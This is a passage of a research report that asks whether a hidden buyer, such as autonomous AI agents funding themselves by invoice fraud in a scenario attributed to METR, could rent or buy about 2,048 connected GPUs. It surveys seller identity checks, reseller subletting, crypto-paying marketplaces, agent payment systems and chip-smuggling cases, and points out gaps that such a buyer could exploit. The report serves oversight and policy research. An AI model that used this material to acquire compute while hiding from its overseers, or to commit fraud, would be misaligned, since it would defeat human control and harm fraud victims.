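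A seller that is paid in advance still doesn't know who owns the customer or what the GPUs are for. It has much less commercial reason to ask, but some reasons remain. If the customer got the money by fraud, the victim can make a claim, which matters for the agents in METR's scenario because they get their money from fake invoices. A customer who uses rented servers to attack other computers causes trouble for the servers' owner. Sellers also hope for repeat business, and a customer who won't explain the project is unlikely to bring it. Export controls give sellers a legal reason to ask, and CoreWeave tells its investors that changes to those rules could limit its ability to serve certain customers.

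Banks do some of the identity checks for the GPU seller. A customer spending millions of dollars normally pays by transfer from a business account, and the bank that opened the account should have identified the company and its beneficial owner. The GPU seller sees only the account holder's name, but an investigator could later ask the bank for the other details. Payment in cryptocurrency can bypass the bank, which is one reason the marketplaces that accept it matter.

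A neocloud renting 256 servers to a new customer very likely confirms that the customer's company exists, since it needs a party to the contract. It probably also asks about the project, because engineers have to set up the network and storage. It is much less clear that the neocloud would trace the company's ownership or verify the customer's account of the project unless the law required it.

### A market with little left to sell

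Late 2026 is a bad time for an unknown customer to place a large order. In October, Nebius' chief revenue officer, Marc Boroditsky, said he expected the company to sell all of its 2027 data-centre capacity and thought 2028 might be similar, according to Ko's Korean news report *"AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*. Boroditsky's job is to sell that capacity, so his forecast might deserve a little skepticism.

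Rental prices support him, though. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures collected by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that since January rents had risen 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the newer B200 and 35 percent for the H100. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age. By 28 November the implied price per GPU-hour was $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for its successor, the B300 (EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026)).

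For the H100, the cheapest of these, the median advertised rate in mid-October was $3.53, from 36 listings by 34 providers, while completed rentals on the neocloud index averaged $2.74, as EconoTimes reported. The samples differ, so the gap isn't purely a discount, but one would expect such a gap if established customers negotiate and strangers pay the list price.

The largest customers reserve far more capacity than a 2,048-GPU order would. Anthropic committed about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026, according to figures from the research firm GlobalData in IT-Online. CoreWeave received about 67 percent of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft and attributed roughly 85 percent of that year's growth to existing customers.

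The remaining 15 percent still amounts to nearly half a billion dollars from new customers. Over the same year, the number of customers who had committed at least $1 million to its cloud grew by about 150 percent. Sellers accept newcomers, and many AI companies are only a few years old, so a new company with a big budget doesn't look strange. But GPUs are scarce, so such a company competes with better-known ones for each block, and the seller can turn down a customer whose story doesn't quite make sense.

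Building new capacity takes too long to help a buyer in a hurry. IREN took about 14 months to get one site from earthworks to a working cluster, which it considers fast. It says a 50-megawatt data centre takes 18 months on average to build, before anyone installs the GPUs. Even then, the first customer has often signed a contract before the building is finished.

A customer without a verified identity can't count on getting spare capacity, because some of it already has a buyer and some is in storage, where nobody can rent it. Through 2032, a $6.3 billion deal requires Nvidia to buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers don't use (Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025)). Amazon has billions of dollars of Nvidia GPUs in warehouses because it lacks the power and buildings to run them, according to sources cited in The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud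 Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans*.

Providers also rent out some capacity on an interruptible basis, meaning they can take the GPUs back. S&P Global Energy publishes separate daily US prices for these rentals. A two-month pretraining run could resume after each interruption, but each time it would need thousands of connected GPUs to be free at once.

Nebius also sells capacity by auction, and Boroditsky mentioned one held the day before he spoke. Price matters more in an auction and a long relationship matters less, which might help a newcomer with a lot of cash, though the seller can still decide who is allowed to bid.

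The market could loosen if neoclouds fail, and investors are worried that they will. Shares of Elice, a South Korean neocloud, fell more than 30 percent after their October debut, and the Australian company Firmus abandoned its stock market listing the same month. The research firm Gartner expects four in five neoclouds to fail or be acquired by the end of the decade.

If a provider failed, its cluster wouldn't necessarily go on the open market. The experts Kulp interviewed expect restructurings in which the data centres and GPUs get a new owner, prices may change, and most customers stay. Customers who lost their capacity would immediately look for a replacement, which one expert warned is very hard to find. An unknown buyer would also have to compete with these customers.

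The months before a failure may matter more for identity checks. GlobalData describes neoclouds as spending far more cash than they generate, and expects those without strong financial backing to merge or find a buyer. A company in that position has good reason to accept several million dollars in advance from a stranger without asking where the money came from. A fall in demand would put more sellers in the same position. Sellers can afford to be cautious today because GPUs are scarce, but that caution could disappear fairly quickly unless the law requires it.

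Terms are similar in China's rental market. In October a provider in eastern China was offering 128 H100 servers, or 1,024 GPUs, for five years at 84,000 yuan per server per month (Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*). That is about 14.58 yuan, or roughly two dollars, per GPU-hour, and 645 million yuan in total. The provider had raised its price partly because more clients were interested, but none had signed yet. A one-year lease elsewhere in China was offered for only slightly more, 87,000 yuan.

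### Resellers

A reseller sells computing time on machines it doesn't own. *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals* (Haranas and Martin, 2026) describes how Nebius, Vultr and other GPU providers are recruiting resellers, which the industry calls channel partners. Many businesses already buy their computers and software through such partners, so recruiting them is a convenient way for a neocloud to reach those businesses.

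In June, Chris Campbell of World Wide Technology, a large American partner, gave an example of what a partner might earn from such a deal. A customer rents 1,000 B300s for a year at $5 an hour each, or about $45 million, and the partner keeps 5 percent, a bit over $2 million. At the implied price of late November, the same GPUs would cost $95 million for a year, though a one-year contract would probably cost less.

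The partner in this example has reasons to know its customer well. It may have supplied the company for years, and it wants to be sure that a $45 million deal won't collapse. But it also stands to gain $2 million if the sale goes through. Which incentive is stronger presumably depends on the partner, and on whether it or the neocloud bears the loss if the customer stops paying.

How much the neocloud learns about the customer depends on who signs the contract. If the partner only introduces the customer and takes a commission, the customer signs with the neocloud, which can run its usual checks. If the partner rents the GPUs in its own name and sublets them, the neocloud's customer is the partner, and the neocloud may never learn the name of the company using the machines unless the agreement requires the partner to disclose it. Such agreements are rarely public, so it is hard to say how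 common that requirement is.

Subletting weakens one of the main arguments for checks at cloud companies. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, argue that these companies can keep verifying their users throughout a rental. With a reseller in between, the owner of the hardware can still cut off access to the machines, but it relies on the reseller to identify who is using them.

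The owner can still often tell from the usage that somebody is pretraining a model. CoreWeave's management software, for example, monitors a cluster's GPUs, network and storage and logs activity. The reseller may know the customer's name but have no access to this data. The companies would have to share information to match the name to the usage, and the reseller may be reluctant because the neocloud could then approach the customer directly.

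The largest deals can have the same gap. Microsoft, CoreWeave's biggest customer, sells cloud services itself, as does Google, which rents GPUs from xAI. CoreWeave knows who Microsoft is, but when a large cloud passes rented capacity on to its own customers, only the large cloud can check them. This is fine if it checks them thoroughly, but more worrying when the company in the middle is small and new, or when its ownership is unclear, as in the dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia GPUs.

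### How well the checks work

There seems to be no published survey or test of how GPU sellers verify their customers' identities. Most of the direct evidence is anecdotal, like the accounts from Wijk and the participant with the three servers, which are from 2024 and concern small rentals. Price lists and annual reports show when a customer has to pay or speak to a salesperson, but they are much less useful for finding out whether anyone examines a new customer's documents.

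Researchers have compared the same sellers in other ways, so a survey would be feasible. In its first ratings of GPU clouds, SemiAnalysis judged service quality from its own tests and customer feedback. It expected the ratings to cover about 90 percent of the rental market by number of GPUs. Apolo, which sells AI infrastructure, compared the cost of the same 16-GPU H100 cluster at 38 providers.

A survey of identity checks could use the same method with several order sizes, such as 16, 256 and 2,048 GPUs. For each size, it would record when a person first looks at the application, which documents the seller requests, and whether anyone checks them against a government register. It would also record whether the seller asks who the beneficial owner is and what the rental is for, repeats the checks when a small customer grows, and relaxes them for customers who pay in full upfront. For resellers,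 the survey would have to trace the order to the hardware's owner and find out whether that owner receives the end customer's name.

The largest orders would be the hardest to test. A seller may leave its most thorough checks until just before it signs, and researchers who only ask for a quote would never see them. To get further, researchers would have to negotiate a contract worth millions of dollars that they don't intend to honour, so they would probably need some sellers to cooperate. Those sellers could share records of how many large applicants they had turned away, and why. But sellers who check carefully would be the most willing to take part, which would make the market look more careful than it is.

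The researchers would also have to be careful about what they publish. A list of companies with weak checks would help regulators, but it would be even more useful to the buyers the checks are meant to stop. Publishing results by class of seller would avoid most of that problem, and the researchers could tell each company about its weak checks in private.

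## How many connected GPUs the crypto-paying marketplaces can supply

A buyer who wants to avoid a neocloud's contract and salespeople might try a compute marketplace. Several accept cryptocurrency, and some advertise hundreds of thousands of GPUs, far more than the 2,048 that trained DeepSeek-V3. But those GPUs are spread across many locations, and no marketplace seems to have documented a connected block close to that size.

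### How a rental works

On Akash, independent suppliers bid for each job. According to Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing*, a renter picks a type of GPU and submits a container (a program packaged with everything it needs to run). Each bid shows the supplier's price, region and uptime record. The renter accepts one, the program starts within minutes, and billing stops when the renter closes the job. In late November 2026, an RTX 4090 gaming card cost $0.36 an hour on average, less than a seventh of an H100's price.

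Akash's software handles the payment between renter and supplier. According to *Akash Network* (Javed, 2026), the software uses the renter's money to buy AKT, the network's cryptocurrency, on the open market. It then destroys those coins and issues ACT, a non-transferable token with a stable dollar value. It holds the ACT during the rental and uses it to pay the supplier, who can convert it back into AKT at the current price. A month-long job therefore costs what the renter expected even if AKT loses a fifth of its value that month.

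Renters don't actually need any cryptocurrency, because Akash's website also takes credit cards.

### Checking that the machines exist

A marketplace doesn't own the machines it lists, so it has to check them remotely. In 2024, false GPUs flooded the listings of io.net, one of the largest networks by advertised size. This was a Sybil attack, in which one party pretends to be many. Networks of this kind typically reward suppliers for connecting hardware, so a supplier can profit from machines that don't exist if nobody tests them.

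io.net has since added tests. "Proof of work" makes a machine solve a computing task that a fake one couldn't, and "proof of time-lock" is meant to show that the GPU stays available for the rental. io.net claims that these tests guarantee that every listed GPU is real and performs as advertised. The anonymous review site CoinClear is less convinced, and considers the number of verified, active and useful GPUs to be substantially lower than the advertised total.

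Akash took longer to build such a system. In mid-2026 its developer, Overclock Labs, asked the network's members to pay for work on verifying suppliers. Overclock Labs' *Core Engineering* (2026) explains that until then the network had given renters no trustworthy signal of whether a supplier was good or even genuine. The new system sorts suppliers into verified tiers.

Hardware can also be verified through "attestation", in which the chips sign a statement about the machine and the software on it. Akash already offers confidential computing, which shields a renter's data from the machine's owner. But in July it was still developing the attestation tools, according to a post reproduced in Simplify's *Akash Network*.

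None of these tests measures whether a fast network connects a GPU to others, so a lone GPU in a garage can pass them all. They also examine only the supplier, so a marketplace that runs them can still know nothing about who rents the machines. Confidential computing hides even the renter's workload from the supplier, although a supplier would still notice thousands of GPUs running at full capacity for two months.

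### Akash's GPUs

Akash's published figures show that its supply falls far short of a pretraining cluster. It attracted many of its best GPUs by subsidising them. In September 2025, Overclock Labs' *Provider Incentive Pilot 3* listed 456 H100s, 88 H200s, 160 A100s (an older data-centre model) and 104 RTX 4090s under subsidy contracts. Even if all 456 H100s had been available, at one site and on a fast network, they would have taken more than eight months to train DeepSeek-V3.

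Then the contracts began to expire. In early 2026, Overclock Labs' *PIP3.5* requested money to keep 24 H100s, 64 H200s and 32 A100s for another year, warning that GPUs would otherwise leave. Many did leave. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* summarises a report by the research firm Messari, which found that Akash's average GPU capacity fell by 57.5 percent in the first quarter, to 334. On average, 84 of those were in use. (TokenPost gives a utilisation of 33.7 percent, but 84 out of 334 is 25 percent.)

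Akash's network had 249 GPUs of all types by late June, of which 119 were busy, according to figures from Akash's own software quoted in Indiebuidl's blog post *Akash Network AKT* (2026). That total was about an eighth of the number DeepSeek used, and many of the GPUs may have been gaming cards.

The other 130 GPUs weren't necessarily available either. Overclock Labs reported that H200s on the network were in use 57 percent of the time between December 2024 and November 2025, but a renter can't use an idle GPU unless its owner bids. In *Akash Network*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe trying to rent a single H200 for SemiAnalysis' ratings, probably towards the end of that period. They couldn't get any H100 or H200, and gave up after a few hours without a bid for an RTX 4090. This was one attempt, and Overclock Labs says that usage sometimes peaked above 95 percent.

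Idle GPUs have since become scarcer. Overclock Labs' *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue Share Proposal* (2026) reports that average utilisation of the subsidised GPUs rose from 59 percent in February to 72 percent in May, and projects 85 percent for June. If the subsidy covered all 120 GPUs in the earlier request, about 18 would be free on average at the projected June rate.

Until recently, Akash also lacked support for InfiniBand, a type of fast link that training clusters often use to exchange data between GPUs in different servers with little delay. Overclock Labs acknowledged that this kept Akash from hosting work that needed such links. It billed 78 hours of engineering for adding the support, out of about 1,360 in the whole proposal. Suppliers can choose whether to install it, and those without suitable hardware are instructed to skip that part of Akash's setup guide.

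Akash now advertises connected clusters but doesn't sell them through its open auction. Instead, customers request a quote and discuss capacity and terms with a specialist. According to Akash Network's *High-Performance Compute for Enterprise AI*, the company invoices these customers in dollars and normally lets them pay after the invoice arrives. The part of Akash that might supply a pretraining cluster therefore works much like an ordinary neocloud, while the part with the least human contact mainly rents out separate machines.

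The public GPU counts may leave out hardware that the specialist could find for a large customer. But Akash's newest source of supply, the Homenode programme, won't help much. It opened for sign-ups in early 2026 and lets people rent out the gaming and workstation cards they have at home, so it could add thousands of GPUs to the total without adding any connected blocks.

### The networks with larger totals

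io.net's numbers are harder to interpret. Own Your Mind, another anonymous review site, compares 327,000 registered GPUs with about 6,720 that the network verifies as active each day, or 2 percent. It is hard to check how the site got the smaller number. The financial site Yellow repeats the network's claim of tens of thousands of "cluster-ready" GPUs in more than 138 countries, and cautions that nobody has audited it.

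Even 6,720 GPUs would be more than three times what DeepSeek used, if they were in one place. Spread evenly over 138 countries, they come to fewer than 50 per country. The real distribution is surely less even, and a large data centre could offer hundreds of GPUs at once. But DEXTools' *What Is io.net?* (2026) describes clusters of up to 10,000 GPUs as combined from different locations. Software can present these GPUs as one cluster, but the data still has to travel between the sites.

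Aethir counts "containers", units of computing power that don't always equal one GPU. It claims more than 435,000 of them at over 200 locations, partly for streaming video games. It has about 3,000 H100s, according to one report, and two-thirds of those would have to be at one site to match DeepSeek's cluster. Nanos, Nishball and Patel note in *Aethir* that buyers have to fill out a form before they can purchase GPU time, and judge that the network is not yet widely used for AI.

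Render matters less here because, according to TXID News, it has concentrated on producing computer graphics. Different machines can draw different frames of a film without exchanging much data, so a network built for that work has little need for fast links.

Gonka, a network for running trained AI models, claims computing power equal to more than 12,000 H100s, including over 9,000 high-memory GPUs, according to Coinlive. The network combines nearly 40 GPU models from many participants, and there is no sign that a customer could rent a few thousand GPUs as one cluster.

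| Network | Advertised size | Data-centre GPUs | Free at a given moment | Largest connected block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | 249 GPUs (June 2026) | 120 in the subsidy request of early 2026 | about 130 of all types (June 2026) | unknown |
| io.net | about 327,000 GPUs | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Aethir | over 435,000 containers | about 3,000 H100s | unknown | unknown |
| Gonka | over 12,000 H100-equivalents | over 9,000 high-memory GPUs | unknown | unknown |

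The advertised totals can't be added together, because several sellers may list the same machine. GPU.net, a smaller marketplace aimed at cryptocurrency users, advertised 121,000 GPUs but had no full-speed H100s or H200s available when SemiAnalysis tested it. The reviewers rented two other machines, one in a Montreal data centre of the neocloud NexGen Cloud and one belonging to Sharon AI in Melbourne. A renter who uses a marketplace to avoid neoclouds may still end up on a neocloud's servers, and the neocloud may have its own rules about large orders.

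### The distance to 2,048

The largest group of identical data-centre GPUs in Akash's 2026 subsidy request is 64 H200s in eight servers. Overclock Labs doesn't say whether they are at one site. If they are, and a fast network connects them, they form a block 1/32 the size of DeepSeek's.

Those 64 GPUs have about 9 terabytes of memory in total, just enough to hold a model like DeepSeek-V3 during training, which needs around 8. But an H200 does arithmetic no faster than an H100, and at the reported number of GPU-hours the training would take roughly five years, with about 3 percent done in two months. The block would be more useful for the small jobs that a buyer can already run on GPUs rented from Nebius without speaking to anyone.

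The gap is unknown for io.net and Aethir because neither has published a figure. Either might have a supplier with 2,048 connected GPUs. But frontier developers badly need capacity, so a network that could deliver such a cluster would have good reason to advertise it. The lack of a published figure is therefore modest evidence that neither network can.

Owners' financial incentives also make a large block of connected GPUs unlikely. H100s rent for about the same on Akash as at neoclouds, so an owner of 256 connected servers would earn no obvious premium on Akash and would give up the security of a long contract. Marketplaces are more attractive to owners who can't get such contracts because they have only a few servers, older chips or gaming cards, or because their servers are free only between two customers.

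That could change if demand fell, because owners of half-empty data centres might list whole clusters by the hour, and a marketplace could then offer much larger blocks of GPUs than it does now. Anyone monitoring these networks should therefore watch the number of GPUs behind a single supplier's bid more closely than the total on a marketplace's front page.

### What paying in cryptocurrency hides

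Most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger that anyone can read. The ledger shows the amount and the addresses of the sender and recipient, but an address is a string of characters derived from a cryptographic key. Marino and Juels (2025) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that this makes most systems pseudonymous rather than anonymous. Some cryptocurrencies may hide more, and some services make payments harder to trace.

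Cryptocurrency users are usually identified when they exchange coins for ordinary money, or the reverse. Regulated exchanges have to identify the customers who buy or sell coins through them, and many answer government requests for that information. An investigator who links one address to an exchange account can often work backwards from there. In METR's scenario, the agents commit invoice fraud, whose victims normally pay by bank transfer, so the agents would have to convert that money to cryptocurrency before they could spend it on a marketplace. An agent that earned cryptocurrency directly could skip this step.

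Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Their issuers are another point of control because they can block an address and freeze the coins in it. Marino and Juels observe that money launderers still use stablecoins, which suggests that freezing is of limited effect. It works only after somebody has identified the address as suspicious, and by then the owner may have moved the coins.

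For a GPU seller, the main attraction of cryptocurrency is that payment is final. A bank can often reverse a card payment if the cardholder complains, but nobody can normally reverse a transfer on a public ledger. This makes payment in advance even safer for the seller, but makes it harder for fraud victims to get their money back.

A pretraining run would be very conspicuous on Akash's ledger. At $2.73 an hour each, 2,048 H100s cost about $134,000 a day. Akash's rental revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $253,250, or about $2,800 a day, so this one customer would increase it almost fiftyfold. According to Javed, customers had spent $5 million on computing in the network's whole history up to that quarter, a total this run would pass in 38 days. Observers wouldn't learn the buyer's name from the ledger, but they would know that someone was buying and which supplier to ask.

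Akash's reserved clusters and Aethir's order form both involve contact with the seller before a large rental starts, whatever the customer pays with. Many of Akash's customers probably pay in ordinary money, since Overclock Labs allows 4 percent of revenue for processing such payments on both hourly and reserved rentals. This doesn't show how carefully the sellers check a customer's identity, but buyers of thousands of GPUs may be asked who they are and can't rely on the payment method to prevent it.

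### Payments made by AI agents

Several companies are building payment systems that software can use without a person clicking a button. In one such system, x402, a website can reply to an agent's request with a price and the web's long-unused "payment required" code, 402. The agent's software then pays in stablecoins and receives what it asked for. A related system, the Agent Payments Protocol, comes from a group of payment companies and also supports stablecoins.

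In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) expect agents that fund themselves to depend on systems like these, because an agent has no personal identity with which to open a bank account. Some clouds and some services that run language models already accept cryptocurrency. But the paper mentions x402 only to illustrate how automatic payments could work, and public evidence that agents use it to rent GPUs seems to be scarce.

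AkashGuard, which a team built at a hackathon in February 2026, is a small example of an agent renting computing power on Akash. It checks every 30 seconds whether a group of online services is working. If one fails and the agent is more than 70 percent confident of its diagnosis, it closes the job, requests a new machine and accepts a supplier's bid. Javed says this needs no human. The team presumably set up the account and supplied the money, and the agent was replacing individual services, but it made the rental decision itself.

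In March the network launched Akash Agents, a website where people can start a ready-made AI agent on rented machines with one click. Messari found that daily rentals increased faster after the launch, according to TokenPost. That is evidence of demand for running agents on Akash, but the user starts the agent and provides the account keys, so it is little evidence of whether agents rent machines on their own.

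Automatic payment is most useful for small, standard purchases with a published price. Akash's connected clusters have no standard size or published price. An agent might be able to send a stablecoin payment within seconds, but it would first have to wait for Akash's specialist, who typically replies within three business days, and then negotiate.

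## What the chip-smuggling cases show about hidden buyers

Marketplaces that accept cryptocurrency probably can't supply a pretraining cluster, so a buyer who wants to stay hidden would have to buy from ordinary sellers under someone else's name. Chinese buyers have allegedly done this for years. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and its prosecutors have since charged people with buying such chips for Chinese customers and declaring a false destination. Delivering export-controlled goods to a user or place other than the one declared is called diversion.

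The chip-smuggling cases are the best public evidence that hidden buyers can get GPUs by the thousand. They are weaker evidence about ownerless agents, because the hidden buyers had money, staff and a place to put the hardware. Most of the details come from indictments and complaints, which are accusations, though guilty pleas back up parts of two cases.

### A realtor and a vacant office

Janford Realtor was a company in Tampa, Florida, that never took part in a real-estate deal. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), its two owners used it as a front to buy GPUs and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two exports delivered 400 A100s between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more, which involved 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s.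 Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 and alleged that the group had received over $3.89 million from China.

An A100 does arithmetic at roughly a third of an H100's speed, so the 400 delivered A100s equal about 130 H100s and would need well over two years to train DeepSeek-V3. The case also shows little about how easily a front company can fool a seller, because one of the four defendants owned the electronics company that supplied GPUs to the group and allegedly knew where they were going.

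The main case in Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation based in Texas, involved Hao Global, a company that Alan Hsu founded in 2014 and that sat inactive for ten years. In October 2024 it began buying H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina while operating from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. By May 2025, Hsu had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips and had paid $53 million. The US attorney in Houston, quoted in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* traces more than $50 million of the funding to wire transfers from China.

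The Wire China found details of one order in the court documents. On 15 January 2025, a Hong Kong logistics company wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid the same amount to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, circuit boards that each carry a server's eight GPUs. The boards held 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s.

The order was for 2,400 GPUs, more than DeepSeek used, with a deposit of less than 3 percent. Neocloud customers on one-year contracts typically pay 25 percent in advance. Lenovo's risk was smaller than the deposit suggests, because the two sides split the order into three transactions and the first shipment was only 32 boards, or 256 GPUs. Shipping in batches lets a supplier stop if the payments stop, but it doesn't establish who is paying.

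The order works out to about $23,000 per GPU. At that price, the $160.8 million would cover around 6,900 GPUs. Prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth reached China, which would be roughly 2,150 GPUs, just above the size of DeepSeek's cluster. The US attorney said law enforcement kept another $100 million worth from leaving.

Commerce Department agents stopped one of Hsu's shipments in Atlanta in February 2025, four months after the buying started. In May, agents received information about GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. Tyler Fox, a Commerce Department agent, describes what followed in the complaint against another defendant (Fox (2025), *Criminal Complaint*). Agents found workers at the warehouse disguising the GPUs as another company's products, and moved the goods to a government-controlled building. The intended recipient thought an undercover agent had stolen them. A member of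 the network offered $1 million to get them back, but wanted them inspected before paying.

Six inspectors turned up, at least four of whom worked for a Virginia IT company with a Chinese parent. Prosecutors charged its head, Benlin Yuan, with conspiracy. They also charged the owner of a New York technology company. One of Yuan's employees gave information to the investigators. Hsu and Hao Global had already pleaded guilty in October 2025.

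### Orders worth hundreds of millions

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server reseller near Los Angeles. The US Department of Justice announced charges of smuggling servers to China through other countries (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026), and an FBI official alleged that the Chinese government was the customer. The purchases date from 2023 and 2024, the last about two years before the arrest.

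*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in the first ten months of 2024. This looks odd because shipping companies normally move servers for somebody else rather than paying for them.

Lui ordered 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped to Kuala Lumpur, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The United States didn't require a licence to ship them to Malaysia. A co-conspirator allegedly then emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China. Each server cost about $281,000, or $35,000 per GPU. That is more than Hsu paid, partly because a complete server includes processors, memory and a case, which a baseboard lacks.

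At the same price, $300 million buys about 1,070 servers, or 8,500 GPUs. Earthmade allegedly also exported A100s, which are cheaper, so the true number of GPUs could be higher and their combined speed lower. If the $300 million includes Earthmade's profit, the GPU count falls.

The largest indictment concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, a California company. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company, a sales manager in Taiwan, and an outside broker named Ting-Wei Sun. The company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it was not a defendant, and it has since called itself a victim.

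According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three defendants directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The executives claimed their own company would use them. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but give no figure for the rest. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* describes the buyer as a Thai corporation that passed the servers to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

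The number of GPUs is uncertain because the servers contained H100s, H200s and the newer B200s in unknown proportions. At Earthmade's price, $510 million buys 14,500 GPUs. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", which would mean each server cost much more than that. If the average was $600,000, the money bought 850 servers with 6,800 GPUs. Even that is more than three times the number DeepSeek used, and those GPUs would have left in about three weeks.

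The manufacturer's compliance staff became suspicious. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment, they put shipments on hold and started audits as the orders grew. Liaw and the sales manager allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. The sales manager also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for all its servers.

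In August 2025, auditors inspected a warehouse where the defendants had allegedly placed non-working replicas. The buyer's storage sites held thousands of them. Some were displayed again for a Commerce Department inspection in December, seven months after the spring shipments. Sun lied to the inspecting officer, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Security cameras had filmed him and another broker preparing the replicas.

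Rybicki, an outside expert quoted by Fortune (2026), called this a serious compliance failure and said the compliance department had apparently not detected the scheme. That may be slightly unfair to the employees who put the shipments on hold. If the indictment is right, they asked the right question, whether the customer had anywhere to run the servers, and senior colleagues helped the customer fake the answer.

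A court filing showed that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for 2 November. *Super Micro Aktie*, a page on a German investor site, reports that the trial began that day. The sales manager had not appeared in court by late November.

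Several smaller or newer cases fit the same pattern. American prosecutors charged three more people with trying to send servers to China through a company in Thailand (CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). Two Chinese nationals allegedly exported chips worth tens of millions of dollars through their California company (SAN's *Two foreign nationals accused of sending Nvidia AI chips back to China*). Taiwan has indicted nine people over smuggling B300s. Singapore is investigating false declarations in server purchases, and its home affairs ministry complained in November that Super Micro had given it only limited cooperation (Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*). Super Micro said it had been responsive.

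### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, is harder to classify. It was reportedly dormant before it went on to buy more than $4 billion of hardware. At the server prices used above for Super Micro, that would buy between 50,000 and 110,000 GPUs, enough for at least twenty-five clusters like DeepSeek's.

The Justice Department is investigating allegations that chips bought by Megaspeed ended up in China. A Wall Street Journal article from late November, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*, mentions no charges against the company. Megaspeed says it complies with the rules and has hired outside lawyers to look into the allegations.

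Unlike Hao Global, Megaspeed is a well-known customer that deals with Nvidia and has a real business. Its sudden growth doesn't prove wrongdoing, because other neoclouds have also gone from almost nothing to billions of dollars of hardware in a few years.

Order size is difficult to use as a warning sign. An order for 2,400 GPUs from a firm with a vacant office ought to worry a supplier. But an order twenty times larger may look normal if it comes from a company with data centres, employees and other customers, even though a small fraction of it would be enough for a pretraining run. If 2,048 GPUs, about 4 percent, went missing from a fleet of 50,000, somebody would have to count carefully to notice.

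A company like Megaspeed also has less need to ship anything. The Journal describes a network of Nvidia partners that set up data centres in places like Malaysia, which Chinese customers such as Alibaba could use remotely. In that arrangement the GPUs stay where the paperwork says they are, and an inspector who counts them would find the right number. The inspector would also have to find out who was logged in. (A United States rule on remote access to advanced chips has been in force since 19 November 2026.)

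Renting is probably the more relevant route for an ownerless agent, because it can log in to a rented server from anywhere, whereas purchased baseboards have to be transported by truck and housed in a building. But none of the prosecutions described above is about a hidden tenant in a rented cluster. The court records therefore contain much less evidence on whether a front company could rent 2,048 GPUs for two months without the cluster's owner finding out who was using them than on how front companies bought hardware.

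### How many GPUs that makes

The table shows the size of each case in GPUs. It uses the prices in the Hao Global and Earthmade orders, and a range of $281,000 to $600,000 per server for Super Micro. The last column divides the number of GPUs by DeepSeek's 2,048.

| Case | Value | Estimated GPUs | DeepSeek-size clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, delivered | not given | 400 (A100s) | 0.2 |
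| Hao Global, reached China | about $50 million | 2,200 | 1.1 |
| Hao Global, bought or sought | $160.8 million | 6,900 | 3.4 |
| Earthmade, allegedly smuggled | over $300 million | 8,500 | 4.2 |
| Super Micro, allegedly diverted in spring 2025 | at least $510 million | 6,800 to 14,500 | 3.3 to 7.1 |
| Super Micro, ordered in 2024 and 2025 | $2.5 billion | 33,000 to 71,000 | 16 to 35 |

If the estimates and allegations are right, three of the four schemes moved enough GPUs for a pretraining run of this size, though Hao Global moved barely enough.

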